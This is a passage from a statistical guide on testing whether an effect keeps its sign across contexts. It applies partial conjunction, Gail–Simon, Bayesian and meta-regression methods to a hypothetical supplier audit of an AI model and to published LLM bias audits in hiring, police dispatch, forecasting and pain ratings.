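One unclear result blocks the claim that the sign holds in every context, even if the other results are strong. The partial conjunction test, which Benjamini and Heller formalised in 2008, instead checks whether the effect is positive in at least r of k contexts. Political scientists have adapted it to test whether the sign of an experimental result generalises. The simplest version has three steps.

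1. Calculate a one-sided p-value for each context and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Take the r-th smallest.
3. Multiply it by k − r + 1.

In the hardest case, exactly r − 1 effects are positive and their p-values are the smallest. The r-th smallest p-value then comes from one of the k − r + 1 contexts without a positive effect. Multiplying it by k − r + 1 is a Bonferroni correction, which allows for the chance that any of those contexts produces a small p-value by luck.

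| Claim about the eight contexts | One-sided p-value used | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 positive | 0.00003 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| At least 2 positive | 0.00135 | 7 | 0.009 |
| At least 3 positive | 0.00135 | 6 | 0.008 |
| At least 4 positive | 0.023 | 5 | 0.11 |
| At least 5 positive | 0.023 | 4 | 0.09 |
| At least 1 negative | 0.00135 | 8 | 0.011 |
| At least 2 negative | 0.023 | 7 | 0.16 |

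The auditor can claim at least three positive contexts but not four. Evidence for "at least three" can't be stronger than evidence for "at least two", so the usual practice is to raise any p-value that is lower than the one before it to match. That changes 0.008 to 0.009 and 0.09 to 0.11 without changing the conclusions. The auditor can report every row without a further correction.

The audit also provides evidence that the effect is negative in at least one context (p = 0.011), which contradicts the claim that it is positive everywhere. The Gail–Simon test for a sign reversal gave nearly the same p-value.

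"At least three" is a lower bound, so it doesn't mean that the other five effects are zero or negative. The best estimate of the same-sign share was six contexts out of eight. The bound is low partly because the Bonferroni version must be valid however the estimates are correlated. If they are independent, the auditor can use Fisher's method, which combines all the remaining p-values instead of using only the smallest. It supports a fourth positive context (p ≈ 0.04). The auditor should choose between the two versions before seeing the results, using Bonferroni if the contexts share base texts.

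### Four experiments in seven countries

In early 2023, a team of political scientists used this test on four well-known international relations experiments. Nearly 60% of the experiments in that field had used American participants, so it was unclear whether the results held elsewhere. The team fixed the predicted sign of each effect beforehand, then ran the four experiments at the same time in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each country.

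| Experiment | Countries with the predicted sign (p < 0.05) | Remaining countries |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval of leaders who make a threat and back down | 7 of 7 | none |
| Reciprocity in foreign investment | 7 of 7 | none |
| International law | 5 of 7 | two with p-values of about 0.05 |
| Reluctance to attack a democracy | 5 of 7 | Nigeria (p = 0.09), India (p = 0.41) |

None of the 28 combinations of experiment and country produced a significant effect in the wrong direction. The clearest exception to the overall pattern was India, where telling people that the target country was a democracy changed their support for an attack by −0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.08. This shows no clear effect, rather than a reversal. The counts for international law depend on the 5% threshold, since a slightly looser one would have given seven out of seven.

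The team had chosen theories that predict the same response from nearly everyone. They also ran an extension of the first experiment, in which theory predicts that hawkish people reward a leader for belligerence and dovish people punish it. This effect was positive in three countries, negative in two and unclear in two, and the average across countries was close to zero. The high counts in the table are therefore good evidence that those four effects keep their sign across countries, but not that effects in general do.

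To draw conclusions about other countries, the researchers need to assume that the effect in an untested country lies between the smallest and largest effects in the tested ones. They call this the range assumption. If all the tested effects are positive, the untested one must be positive too. But the range assumption already includes most of what we wanted to know, that no untested country falls below the lowest tested one, and data from the seven countries can't confirm it. It also doesn't determine the sign when only five of the seven countries pass, because the lowest tested effect may then be zero or negative. In the supplier audit, the estimates run from −3 to +4, so under this assumption the effect in the shop tool could have either sign.

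### Matching the comparisons

The seven-country team kept the treatments and outcome questions identical, so its results are harmonised in Slough and Tyson's sense. Slough and Tyson divide the difference between two estimates into three parts. The first is sampling error. The second, the target discrepancy, is the difference that remains when the same design is used in two settings. The third, the artifactual discrepancy, comes from differences between the designs. For example, if two trials give different doses of a drug, we should expect different effects even in the same patients.

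More trials reduce only the first part. Slough and Tyson prove that adding studies with different designs can't shrink the set of cases in which the signs differ for artifactual reasons, and may enlarge it.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* summarises a project in which fifteen research teams independently designed studies to answer the same five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition. The organisers randomly assigned more than 15,000 people to the versions of the studies. Effect sizes varied widely between versions meant to test the same hypothesis, even though random assignment had made the groups comparable.

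For the suppliers, the auditor should use the same pairs of names in conversations and in screenings. If the conversations compared a household name with an unknown firm and the screenings compared two fairly well-known firms, a difference in sign could come from the names. The auditor should also measure the same outcome in both, because a supplier's share of first places and its share of mentions anywhere in the answer can move in opposite directions.

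Slough and Tyson recommend that researchers first run the same design in several settings, then vary the design within one setting, and only then vary both. Their proofs require designs that are the same in all relevant respects, which few audits of real products can achieve. They leave the case of "sufficiently close" designs for future research. If an effect changes gradually with the design, a small mismatch can flip its sign only when the effect is already near zero. An effect of +10 points would probably stay positive under slightly different instructions, while one of +1 might not.

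### Two contexts

Slough and Tyson propose comparing two contexts with matched designs by multiplying their estimates, since the product is negative when the signs differ. The null hypothesis is that the true effects have the same sign, as in the Gail–Simon test.

For this test, Slough and Tyson used a Bonferroni correction, which at the 5% level requires both estimates to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, on opposite sides. In *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024) show that the lower Gail–Simon threshold for two contexts, about 1.64, is enough unless the correlation between the estimates is below about −0.75. Using the lower threshold halves the p-value for one published study of mammography, from 0.043 to 0.0215.

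The test remains very conservative near zero. If both true effects are zero, it rejects a shared sign only 0.5% of the time. Miller and colleagues construct another test that avoids this weakness. It divides the distances from zero into bins and reports opposite signs whenever two estimates on different sides of zero fall into matching bins, so estimates of +0.01 and −0.01 standard errors would count as significant evidence of opposite signs. They advise against using it. They also prove that, for uncorrelated and positively correlated estimates, their recommended test is the most powerful valid test among those that never lose significance when the estimates move further from zero.

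The same rule can be used to conclude that two effects share a sign. In one application, trade affects local labour markets, which affect support for far-right parties. This indirect effect is positive only if its two components have the same sign, so the null hypothesis is that they don't. Rejecting it requires both estimates to lie on the same side of zero and at least 1.64 standard errors from it. The p-values in two versions of the analysis are 0.015 and 0.013.

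For the suppliers, this test shows a shared sign for conversations 4 and 5, whose estimates are both two standard errors above zero (p = 0.023). It doesn't show one for conversations 5 and 6 (p = 0.16). Miller and colleagues cover only two effects. For more than two, they refer readers to Gail and Simon's test when the estimates are uncorrelated, and to a 2023 paper by Deborah Kim when they are correlated.

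### The "every study" model

A Bayesian analysis can compare a shared sign directly with mixed signs, without making either the default. Rouder, Haaf and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Overall Effects*, set up four models for the true effects in a meta-analysis:

- all of them are zero;
- all of them equal the same nonzero value;
- they differ in size but have the same sign;
- some are positive and others negative.

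They then calculate Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. In one example, they ask whether violent video games increase aggression in every study, not just on average.

Haaf and Rouder develop the third model in *Does Every Study?* (2023). They argue that researchers should ask whether all effects share a sign before interpreting the average, because an average of positive and negative effects may mix different mechanisms. They apply this approach to Carbajal and colleagues' *A meta-analysis of infants' word-form recognition*, which combines studies of whether infants recognise familiar words. The average effect grew with age and was larger for infants learning Romance languages. These differences in size are compatible with a positive effect in every study. To test whether the effect is positive in every study, they compare the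 "every study" model, which imposes one constraint per study, with alternatives that include an unconstrained model. They also show how to include predictors such as age.

The *meta_ordered* function in the metaBMA software calculates an encompassing Bayes factor. It takes the posterior probability (after seeing the data) that all effects have the predicted sign and divides it by the prior probability (before seeing the data), both under the unconstrained model.

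The prior probability depends on how the analyst expects the effects to be related, and that expectation can change the answer considerably. To show this, we analyse the suppliers with two priors. Both give each true effect a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. In the first, the effects are independent. In the second, half of the variance comes from a mean that all contexts share, so a positive effect in one context makes positive effects elsewhere more likely.

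| | Independent effects | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Six conversations all positive: prior probability | 1.6% | 14% |
| Six conversations all positive: posterior probability | 78% | 88% |
| Bayes factor for a positive sign in all six conversations | 50 | 6 |
| Bayes factor for a positive sign in all eight contexts | 1/80 | about 1/290 |

Both priors lead to a clear rejection of the hypothesis that the sign is positive in all eight contexts. For the six conversations, both Bayes factors favour a shared sign, but one is about eight times as large as the other. A Bayes factor of 50 is less decisive than it sounds, because it only raises a 1.6% probability to 78%. More trials can't remove the difference that the choice of prior makes, because a posterior probability can't exceed 100%. This limits the Bayes factor for the six conversations to 64 with the first prior and 7 with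 the second.

The one-sided tests gave less support for a shared sign across the six conversations, because conversation 6 failed its individual test. The Bayesian model can support a shared sign even when one result is unclear. Whether that is appropriate depends on how serious a mistake would be. A probability of 78% or 88% may be enough to guide further testing, but it leaves a substantial chance that at least one conversation has a negative effect.

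An auditor should therefore report the prior and repeat the analysis with other priors. The result also depends on which models are compared. *Meta-Analysis with Order-Constrained Study Effects*, the source code for the same software, leaves out of its comparison a model in which effects vary around an average of exactly zero. An auditor who suspects that a tendency reverses between contexts and cancels out on average should add that model.

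Another objection is that Haaf and Rouder's earlier models for differences between individuals assume normally distributed observations, a common criticism that Faulkenberry (2022) describes in *A note on the normality assumption for Bayesian models of constraint*. The objection matters less for the suppliers, because an average of 2,500 choices is close to normal even though each choice is between two suppliers.

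### From the tested contexts to all contexts

Even if we knew for certain that the sign holds in every tested context, it could still fail in an untested one. But if the auditor drew the tested contexts at random, we can calculate how common such exceptions might be.

Suppose a share q of all contexts have a zero or negative effect. The chance that n randomly drawn contexts all have positive effects is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

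q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random contexts, all truly positive | Share of all contexts that could still be zero or negative |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if the tendency is positive in all twenty sampled contexts, up to about one context in seven could still be an exception. No finite sample brings this limit to zero, so a random sample can support "nearly every context" but never "every context".

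The table assumes that the auditor knows the true signs. In practice, a context with no positive effect passes a one-sided test up to 5% of the time. Allowing for this raises the limit for twenty contexts only from 13.9% to 14.6%, and the number of contexts needed to bring the limit below 5% only from 59 to 62. Finding one context with a negative effect in the sample raises that number more, from 59 to 93, even with perfect measurements.

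If the auditor draws contexts from a list of all known uses, the limit applies to the share of uses with an exception. If the auditor instead draws requests from the usage logs and tests the context of each one, the limit applies to the share of requests, so a rare use could have the opposite sign and hardly affect the result. The draws also have to be independent, because twenty contexts from three customers give much less information about the other customers than twenty contexts from twenty customers.

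A hand-picked set of countries puts no upper limit on the share that are exceptions. The political scientists chose seven democracies for their differences in military spending, years of democracy and human rights treaties, which is a sensible way to look for exceptions but not to estimate how common they are. Even if the seven had been a random sample, positive effects in all of them would have left room for exceptions in up to 35% of countries.

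## Which kinds of context carry which sign?

In the supplier audit, both negative estimates come from bulk screening and all six positive ones from conversations. An auditor can check whether such a pattern is real with stratified evaluation, which divides the contexts into groups (strata) by a feature known before the measurements, such as the kind of use. The auditor then estimates the effect in each stratum and tests the difference between strata.

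The six conversations average +2.5 points, with a standard error of √(1/6) ≈ 0.41 and an interval from +1.7 to +3.3. The two screenings average −2.5, with a standard error of √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 and an interval from −3.9 to −1.1. The difference of 5 points has a standard error of √(1/6 + 1/2) ≈ 0.82, so the difference is about six standard errors from zero.

Cochran's Q, the measure of the total spread, splits along the same lines.

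| Source of spread | Q | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the strata: 6 × (2.5 − 1.25)² + 2 × (−2.5 − 1.25)² | 37.5 | 1 | 0.000000001 |
| Within conversations | 5.5 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Within screenings | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Total | 43.5 | 7 | 0.0000003 |

The two within-stratum values add up to 6.0 on 6 degrees of freedom, which is what sampling error alone would produce on average. The strata therefore account for the heterogeneity, and the estimate of τ² falls from 5.2 to zero. Some variation within strata may remain, especially in screening, where the auditor has only two contexts.

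Stratifying also strengthens the evidence for a reversal. When the auditor applies the Gail–Simon test to the two stratum averages instead of the eight contexts, the p-value drops from 0.011 to 0.0002, because the test no longer has to allow for seven contexts with no true effect.

### Strata chosen after seeing the results

These p-values are valid only if the auditor chose the strata in advance, as Cochrane (2016) requires for subgroup analyses in medical reviews. JBI's *Subgroups in meta analysis* adds that reviewers should use few subgroups and justify each one.

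The p-value of one in a billion for the 5-point gap accounts only for sampling error. A stricter test also allows the true effects to differ between contexts for reasons unrelated to the kind of use. If the kind of use makes no difference, the "screening" label is equally likely to apply to any two of the eight contexts. Only one of the 28 possible pairs, the two contexts with the lowest estimates, gives a gap of 5 points or more, so the chance of such a gap is 1 in 28, or 3.6%.

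An auditor who first finds the two lowest estimates and then looks for a shared feature will pick that pair every time, so the 3.6% probability becomes 100%. Most of the gap would also appear without real strata. In eight draws from a single normal distribution with the same spread as our estimates, the lowest two average about 3.8 points below the other six.

The auditor would still know that the effects differ, but not that screening is the reason. Testing whether it is requires new screening contexts, because more trials in the two old ones would only confirm that their effects are negative. Suppose the auditor measures the effect precisely in four new screening contexts and finds that it is negative in all four. If screening contexts had the same 29% chance of a negative effect as any other context, this would happen in less than 1% of audits.

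### Several features at once

Conversations and screenings differ in more than the kind of use. Screenings may also involve longer lists of suppliers. Meta-regression estimates the contributions of several features together:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁x₁ᵢ + β₂x₂ᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here x₁ is 1 for a screening and 0 for a conversation, x₂ is 1 for a long list and 0 for a short one, and uᵢ is the true variation that the features don't explain. The model reproduces the stratified result when x₁ is the only feature, with β₀ = +2.5 and β₁ = −5.

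Suppose that conversations 5 and 6 also had long lists. The four contexts with long lists average −0.5 and the four with short lists average +3, so long lists seem to lower the effect by 3.5 points. Most of that difference comes from the screenings. With both features in the model, the coefficient for list length shrinks to −1.5 (standard error 0.87), which is the difference between conversations with long lists and those with short ones. The coefficient for screening is −4 (standard error 1), which is the difference between screenings and conversations with long lists.

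This result depends on the assumption that list length matters equally in both kinds of use, which can't be tested with these data because no screening had a short list. If long lists had appeared only in screenings, x₁ and x₂ would be identical, and no number of trials could separate their effects.

Eight contexts are also too few by the usual standard. Cochrane EPOC, a group that reviews research on the organisation of health care, advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) say in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate the causes of heterogeneity reliably.

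Unlike these reviewers, an auditor can create the missing context by running a screening with a short list. *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews* distinguishes comparisons within a trial, where both subgroups come from the same study and population, from comparisons between trials. If the auditor changes only the list length in one screening task, the comparison is within a trial, so nothing else can explain the difference.

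*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied this approach to hiring by varying the language of the job posting and controlling the rest. Models favoured non-White candidates when the posting used inclusive language and disadvantaged them when it used coded exclusionary language, such as talk of cultural fit. The study describes the two patterns as coexisting across models, but a reversal within one model would require that model to show both.

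Auditors who have kept every answer can also model those answers instead of the eight averages. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalized linear mixed models for AI benchmarks. These models can handle yes-or-no outcomes and show how much of the variance comes from each source.

### Deployment weights

The stratum averages also settle the question of the overall effect, once the company knows how it uses the model. If a share p of all decisions are screenings, the overall effect is

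(1 − p) × 2.5 + p × (−2.5) = 2.5 − 5p

| Share of decisions in screening | Overall effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.0 | +1.3 to +2.7 |
| 25% (the mix in the audit) | +1.25 | +0.6 to +1.9 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.8 to +0.8 |
| 60% | −0.5 | −1.4 to +0.4 |
| 90% | −2.0 | −3.2 to −0.8 |

The estimate changes sign at 50%. Because of sampling error, the sign is unclear for any share between about 36% and 70%. If a company's purchasing department starts to use the model heavily, the overall effect could therefore change sign without any change to the model.

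The weights should be based on the number of decisions, since a single screening request may rank 200 suppliers. They also differ from standard meta-analysis weights. The inverse-variance method that Deeks and colleagues describe gives more weight to more precise estimates, which minimises the error of the pooled result. If the auditor had collected 10,000 choices in each screening instead of 2,500, each screening would count four times as much as a conversation. A pooled mean that leaves out τ would then be (6 × 2.5 − 8 × 2.5) / 14 ≈ −0.4, with the sign changed only because the auditor ran more trials in one stratum.

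### Partial pooling

An estimate from a single context is noisy, while the average over all contexts ignores their differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each estimate toward the mean:

θ̂ᵢ = μ̂ + τ² / (τ² + sᵢ²) × (yᵢ − μ̂)

The fraction is the weight on the context's own data. For screening 2 it is 5.2 / 6.2 ≈ 0.84, so the estimate of −3 becomes 1.25 − 0.84 × 4.25 ≈ −2.3. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends partial pooling for language model evaluations because it gives more stable estimates than complete pooling or no pooling, especially when some items have much less data than others.

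The pull can hide contexts with the minority sign because it is always toward the majority, and it is strongest where data are scarce. In the table, the estimate stays at −3, the mean at 1.25 and τ² at 5.2, and only the number of choices changes.

| Choices in screening 2 | Weight on its own estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | +0.5 |
| 625 | 0.57 | −1.2 |
| 2,500 | 0.84 | −2.3 |
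| 10,000 | 0.95 | −2.8 |

With 100 choices, the context gets a positive estimate, although its own data give an estimate of −3 with a standard error of 5. That is weak evidence, so the positive estimate can be a reasonable guess if nothing else is known about the context. But we know it is a screening, and the other screening was negative too.

Replacing μ̂ and τ² with the values for the stratum corrects this. The estimate for Screening 2 then moves toward −2.5 instead of +1.25 and stays negative in every row. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly shares information among the subdomains of a domain and treats the domains as independent, although it estimates reliability rather than direction.

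Pooling within a stratum can still hide an exception. Since the estimated variation among conversations is close to zero, pooling would move conversation 6 from +1 to about +2.5 and would turn a slightly negative estimate positive. The auditor should therefore publish the unpooled estimates next to the pooled ones.

### Opposite signs in police dispatch

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to assign emergency calls a priority from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (immediate specialised response). They wrote fifteen scenarios in English and Mandarin, five each for religion, race and gender. For religion and race, one version of the transcript included a cue, such as a hijab or the words "Black man", and the other had no cue. For gender, they compared a woman with a man. Each model rated each version 30 times,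 with ten different pairs of opening and closing phrases.

In the six scenarios that described violence in progress, the models almost always gave the call priority 4, whoever was involved. The average change was 0.015 levels in these scenarios and 0.207 in the other nine, where the right priority was less obvious. Guey and colleagues had planned to compare levels of severity, but they introduce these two groups by their results, so the exact size of the difference deserves some caution.

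Both figures are averages of absolute changes, which discard the sign. *Compared to What?* (2026) warns that aggregate metrics can miss effects and uses regression to recover their direction. For religion and race, a positive signed average over the eleven models means that the cue raised the priority. For gender, it means a higher priority for the woman.

| Scenario | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
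| Muslim-coded man leaves a bag in the subway | +0.385 (p < 0.001) | +0.227 (p < 0.001) |
| Muslim-coded man loiters at a monument | −0.233 (p < 0.001) | −0.261 (p < 0.001) |
| Black man harasses people outside a bar | +0.116 (p = 0.002) | +0.062 (p = 0.11) |
| Black man follows the caller home | −0.220 (p = 0.001) | −0.110 (p = 0.075) |
| Someone follows a woman rather than a man home | +0.267 (p < 0.001) | +0.368 (p < 0.001) |
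| Neighbour with bruises is a woman rather than a man | +0.091 (p = 0.001) | +0.202 (p < 0.001) |

The religious cue raised the priority in one scenario and lowered it in another, in both languages. The racial cue did the same in English. Guey and colleagues tested whether each average differed from zero. They didn't test for a reversal, but their p-values are small enough to pass such a test. With fifteen scenarios, the range test requires an estimate at least 2.7 standard errors from zero on each side. All four English averages for these cues are at least 3 standard errors from zero.

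The p-values are probably too small because the 30 runs reuse ten phrasings at a temperature of zero, so they aren't independent. The averages also combine very different results from different models. In the Mandarin monument scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 2 levels and DeepSeek V3.2 by 1.53. The published average of −0.261 implies that the other nine models raised it by an average of about 0.07. If we treat the eleven models as the sample, the average is at most 1.2 standard errors from zero.

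The audit is therefore good evidence that the average of these eleven models reverses between scenarios, but weak evidence about models in general. DeepSeek shows a reversal within one model more clearly, since it also raised the priority for the abandoned bag. However, Guey and colleagues don't compare its two effects directly.

### English and Mandarin

In Guey and colleagues' study, the average effect had the same sign in both languages in nine scenarios and opposite signs in three. It was zero in the remaining three. These results don't support their conclusion that bias "inverts in direction across languages", if direction means the sign.

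One of the three disagreements occurs in a scenario about reporting a stolen bicycle, where the effects are −0.029 and +0.022, neither distinguishable from zero. No scenario average with a p-value is significantly positive in one language and significantly negative in the other. These sign changes were only observed.

The effects of gender were larger in Mandarin, with an average absolute change of 0.154 compared with 0.079 in English, while the effects of race were larger in English, at 0.109 compared with 0.055 in Mandarin.

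The agreement on sign isn't conclusive either. If each of the twelve nonzero scenarios were a coin flip, there would be about a 7% chance that at least nine agreed. Guey and colleagues also test whether the direction is preserved by reporting correlations between the two languages, which are 0.56 for religion, 0.45 for race and 0.30 for gender. But a correlation doesn't depend on the average effect in each language. Effects of +1, +2 and +3 in English and −3, −2 and −1 in Mandarin would correlate perfectly but have opposite signs in every case.

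*BiasLab* (2026) found stronger agreement on six workplace topics, including employment gaps and the use of AI in hiring. In all twelve languages, the average preference had the same sign as the overall result on every topic, and only its size varied. The two studies measured different things, so the contrast doesn't show that the sign is more stable for workplace topics than for police calls.

### Hiring in two sectors

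Other audits found the same sign in every stratum. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10 and varied only the candidate's name. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found for ten of their thirteen models.

Hoffstedde and colleagues found a positive effect in both finance (+0.23) and healthcare (+0.19), measured in standard deviations of the paired differences. They chose these sectors because they are at opposite ends of the gender balance in the Japanese labour market, so the sign might have differed between them if the models followed local stereotypes. The effect was also positive for all four jobs, from +0.17 for nurses to +0.26 for secretaries.

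The paper describes the comparison of sectors as exploratory and reports no test of the difference. The published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.09, and even that assumes repeated scores of the same résumé are independent. The difference in size between sectors is therefore unproven, but there is good evidence that the average effect across the five models is positive in each sector.

The effect varied much more between models, from +0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B to +0.38 for GPT-4o. Hoffstedde and colleagues call the Llama result non-significant (p = 0.085), but earlier research had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible, and it gives p = 0.043. If every context must pass its own one-sided test, the claim that all five models favour women just passes, provided the intervals are not too narrow. Their main statistical model lets average scores differ between models but assumes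 the same gender effect for all of them, so its interval doesn't include the variation in that effect between models.

### Forecasts on five topics

The sign is also the same everywhere in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), but the evidence is thinner. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models by now, to estimate the probability of events in questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The bias is the average forecast minus the share of questions that resolved to "yes", so a positive number means the models expected too many events to happen.

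The standard errors below are rough calculations from the models' overall accuracy, because Spiro gives none by category.

| Category | Questions | Average bias | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 109 | +0.074 | 0.04 |
| Economics | 31 | +0.079 | 0.07 |
| Health | 40 | +0.121 | 0.06 |
| Society | 46 | +0.167 | 0.05 |
| Technology | 24 | +0.249 | 0.08 |

All five estimates are positive, but the one for economics is only about one standard error from zero, so the data don't establish a positive bias in every category. They also don't establish that the categories differ, even though the bias looks three times as large for technology as for geopolitics. With these standard errors, Q is about 5.7 on 4 degrees of freedom (p = 0.23).

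Spiro also reports that the average bias of the site's human forecasters on technology questions changed sign, from +0.250 before the release of ChatGPT to −0.081 afterwards. The second figure comes from eight questions and is easily compatible with zero, so the data don't establish that the bias reversed.

### A tested change in pain ratings

Young and Matthews compared ratings of Black and White patients' pain in 17 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. When the prompt stated the patient's race, the difference was positive (higher ratings for Black patients) in 15 of the 17, with a median of +0.03 on a 0–10 scale. When only a name suggested race, the difference was positive in 12, with a median of +0.02. The difference between women and men had no consistent sign.

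Coin flips would produce a split as uneven as 15 to 2 about 0.2% of the time, and one as uneven as 12 to 5 about 14% of the time. But the configurations aren't independent, because some share weights and all rated the same 50 cases. Young and Matthews therefore treat the counts as descriptive.

They did test whether switching on reasoning, which makes a model work through a problem before answering, changes these differences. With names as the only cue, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.14 points higher than White men's without reasoning. With reasoning, the difference fell by 0.21 points to about −0.07. After correction, the change is significant (p = 0.027), but neither +0.14 nor −0.07 differs significantly from zero. The test therefore supports a change in the difference, but not a reversal of its sign.

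The change may come from different ratings for White men, with whom every group is compared, rather than for Black patients. The differences for Hispanic men, Asian men and Asian women fell by about 0.15 points at the same time, and Young and Matthews note that this pattern appears when ratings for the comparison group shift. When the prompt stated the patient's race, the difference for Black men was +0.15 with and without reasoning.

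The 50 cases cover five kinds of pain, such as cancer pain and pain after surgery, with ten cases each. Kind of pain would be a natural way to group the cases, but ten cases are too few to show the sign of such a weak tendency. The DeepSeek estimates have a standard error of about 0.04 points over 50 cases, which would rise to about 0.09 over ten. If the true effect were +0.03 in all five kinds of pain, an auditor should expect about two of the five estimates to be negative.

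## Does the direction survive a change of cue, wording or answer format?

The model has to give one recommendation in the supplier conversations and a ranking in the bulk screenings, so the 5-point gap between them might come from the answer format rather than the kind of use. The auditor can check by asking for a ranking in a conversation and a single recommendation in a screening. The sign could also depend on the cue that shows which supplier is better known and on the wording of the instruction. Researchers have tested all three factors on language models.

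### Four cues for the same group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared cues for race and gender on 14.8 million prompts. They built these from 501 questions about healthcare, salaries and legal rights, chosen so that the correct answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered the prompts.

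The prompts signalled race in one of four ways:

- a first name from one of three lists, in a line that imitates the model's memory of the user;
- dialect, with the question translated into African American Vernacular English;
- dialogue history, an earlier conversation between a language model and a Black or White person, from one of two collections;
- an explicit label, such as "User is a Black male".

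For gender, they used every cue except dialect.

They measured how far each cue moved the answers from those the model gave without any cue, then correlated these shifts across questions. The results for race were as follows.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different name lists, same group | 0.99 |
| The two dialogue collections, same group | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels, same group | 0.84 |
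| Dialogue history and other types of cue, same group | 0.7 |
| Dialect and other types of cue, same group | 0.49 |
| All types of cue, same group | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

The answers depended more on the type of cue than on the group it signalled. Adding a memory line or a long conversation changes the answers whoever the user is, and these correlations mostly reflect that change. Even with a correlation of 0.99 for names, the gap between Black and White users may not have the same sign with every list of names.

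Tonneau and colleagues measured the gap by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The outcome was the share of "yes" answers or the recommended salary. They counted a reversal when two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with 95% intervals that didn't overlap. Of the 9 combinations of task and model, 8 had a reversal for race and 8 had one for gender.

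That rule is too lenient, because two intervals that don't overlap show that the ratios differ from each other, but not that both differ from 1. For race in Llama's legal advice, the ratios ranged from 0.950 to 1.000, which is a gap under one cue and no gap under another. Only three of the eight reversals for race and two of the eight for gender had ratios that reached at least 1% above and 1% below parity. One of the three for race was GPT-5.2's legal advice, where the Black–White ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the cue.

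Dialect produced the largest gap in salaries. OLMo recommended salaries 8% lower when the question was in African American Vernacular English, while no other cue raised them by more than 0.6%. But when Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo to guess the writer's race, it never answered "Black" for these prompts, so it was apparently responding to the language itself. The study also had no dialect that signalled a White user, so it compared these prompts with the original question in standard English. Both points make it hard to treat the result as OLMo's response to race in general, although people who write in this dialect would still get lower figures.

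### How much disagreement would chance produce?

Tonneau and colleagues also counted the cues whose verdict differed from the most common one for the same task and model. For race, 23 of 71 differed (32.4%), and for gender, 14 of 62 (22.6%). They conclude that an audit with a single cue would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases.

Some disagreement would occur even if the models had no tendency at all. Suppose each of n cues produced a positive or negative estimate at random. The expected share in the minority would be

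Σ min(h, n − h) × C(n, h) / (n × 2ⁿ), for h = 0 to n

where h is the number of positive estimates. This gives 34% for seven cues and 36% for eight. Most combinations in the study had eight cues for race and seven for gender.

However, the cues aren't independent. The name lists share the same questions and the same memory line, and their effects on the answers have a correlation of 0.99. In the extreme case, where the three name lists always agree with each other and the two dialogue collections do too, the expected disagreement is lower.

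| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Reported disagreement | 32.4% | 22.6% |
| Random signs, all cues independent | 36% | 34% |
| Random signs, name lists and dialogue collections each in full agreement | about 30% | about 27% |

The race figure is about what random signs would produce. The gender figure is well below the rate for independent cues, but not far below the rate for cues that move together.

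This comparison is rough because the study allowed three verdicts: a gap in one direction, a gap in the other, or parity. In two of the combinations for race, five of the eight cues disagreed with the most common verdict, which would be impossible with only two verdicts. So Tonneau and colleagues kept near-zero differences in the count and classed at least some of them as parity. When the most common verdict was a gap, a cue that showed parity counted as disagreeing, even though it didn't show a gap in the opposite direction.

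They don't state how close to 1 a ratio had to be to count as parity, and the expected disagreement depends heavily on that rule. If parity meant that the 95% interval contained 1, models with no tendency would produce only about 5% disagreement, and 32.4% would be strong evidence that the cue matters. If all three verdicts were equally likely, eight independent cues would produce about 49% disagreement. We therefore can't tell from the 32.4% how often changing the cue reverses the sign. A better count would include only pairs of cues where one ratio is above 1 and the other is below it, each by more than sampling error and a margin fixed in advance.

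### Rewording the question

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested whether making a prompt resemble a bias test changes the result. They gave six open models descriptions of people, such as a person with long hair or a moustache, and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. For example, one version asked for the first word that came to mind, and another asked for the first "gendered pronoun".

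Both changes made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. On average, about half of the probability moved from one pronoun to another. Gao and Kreiss describe this as models changing their pronoun in half of the cases, but they measured the distance between distributions, which can be large even when the most likely pronoun stays the same.

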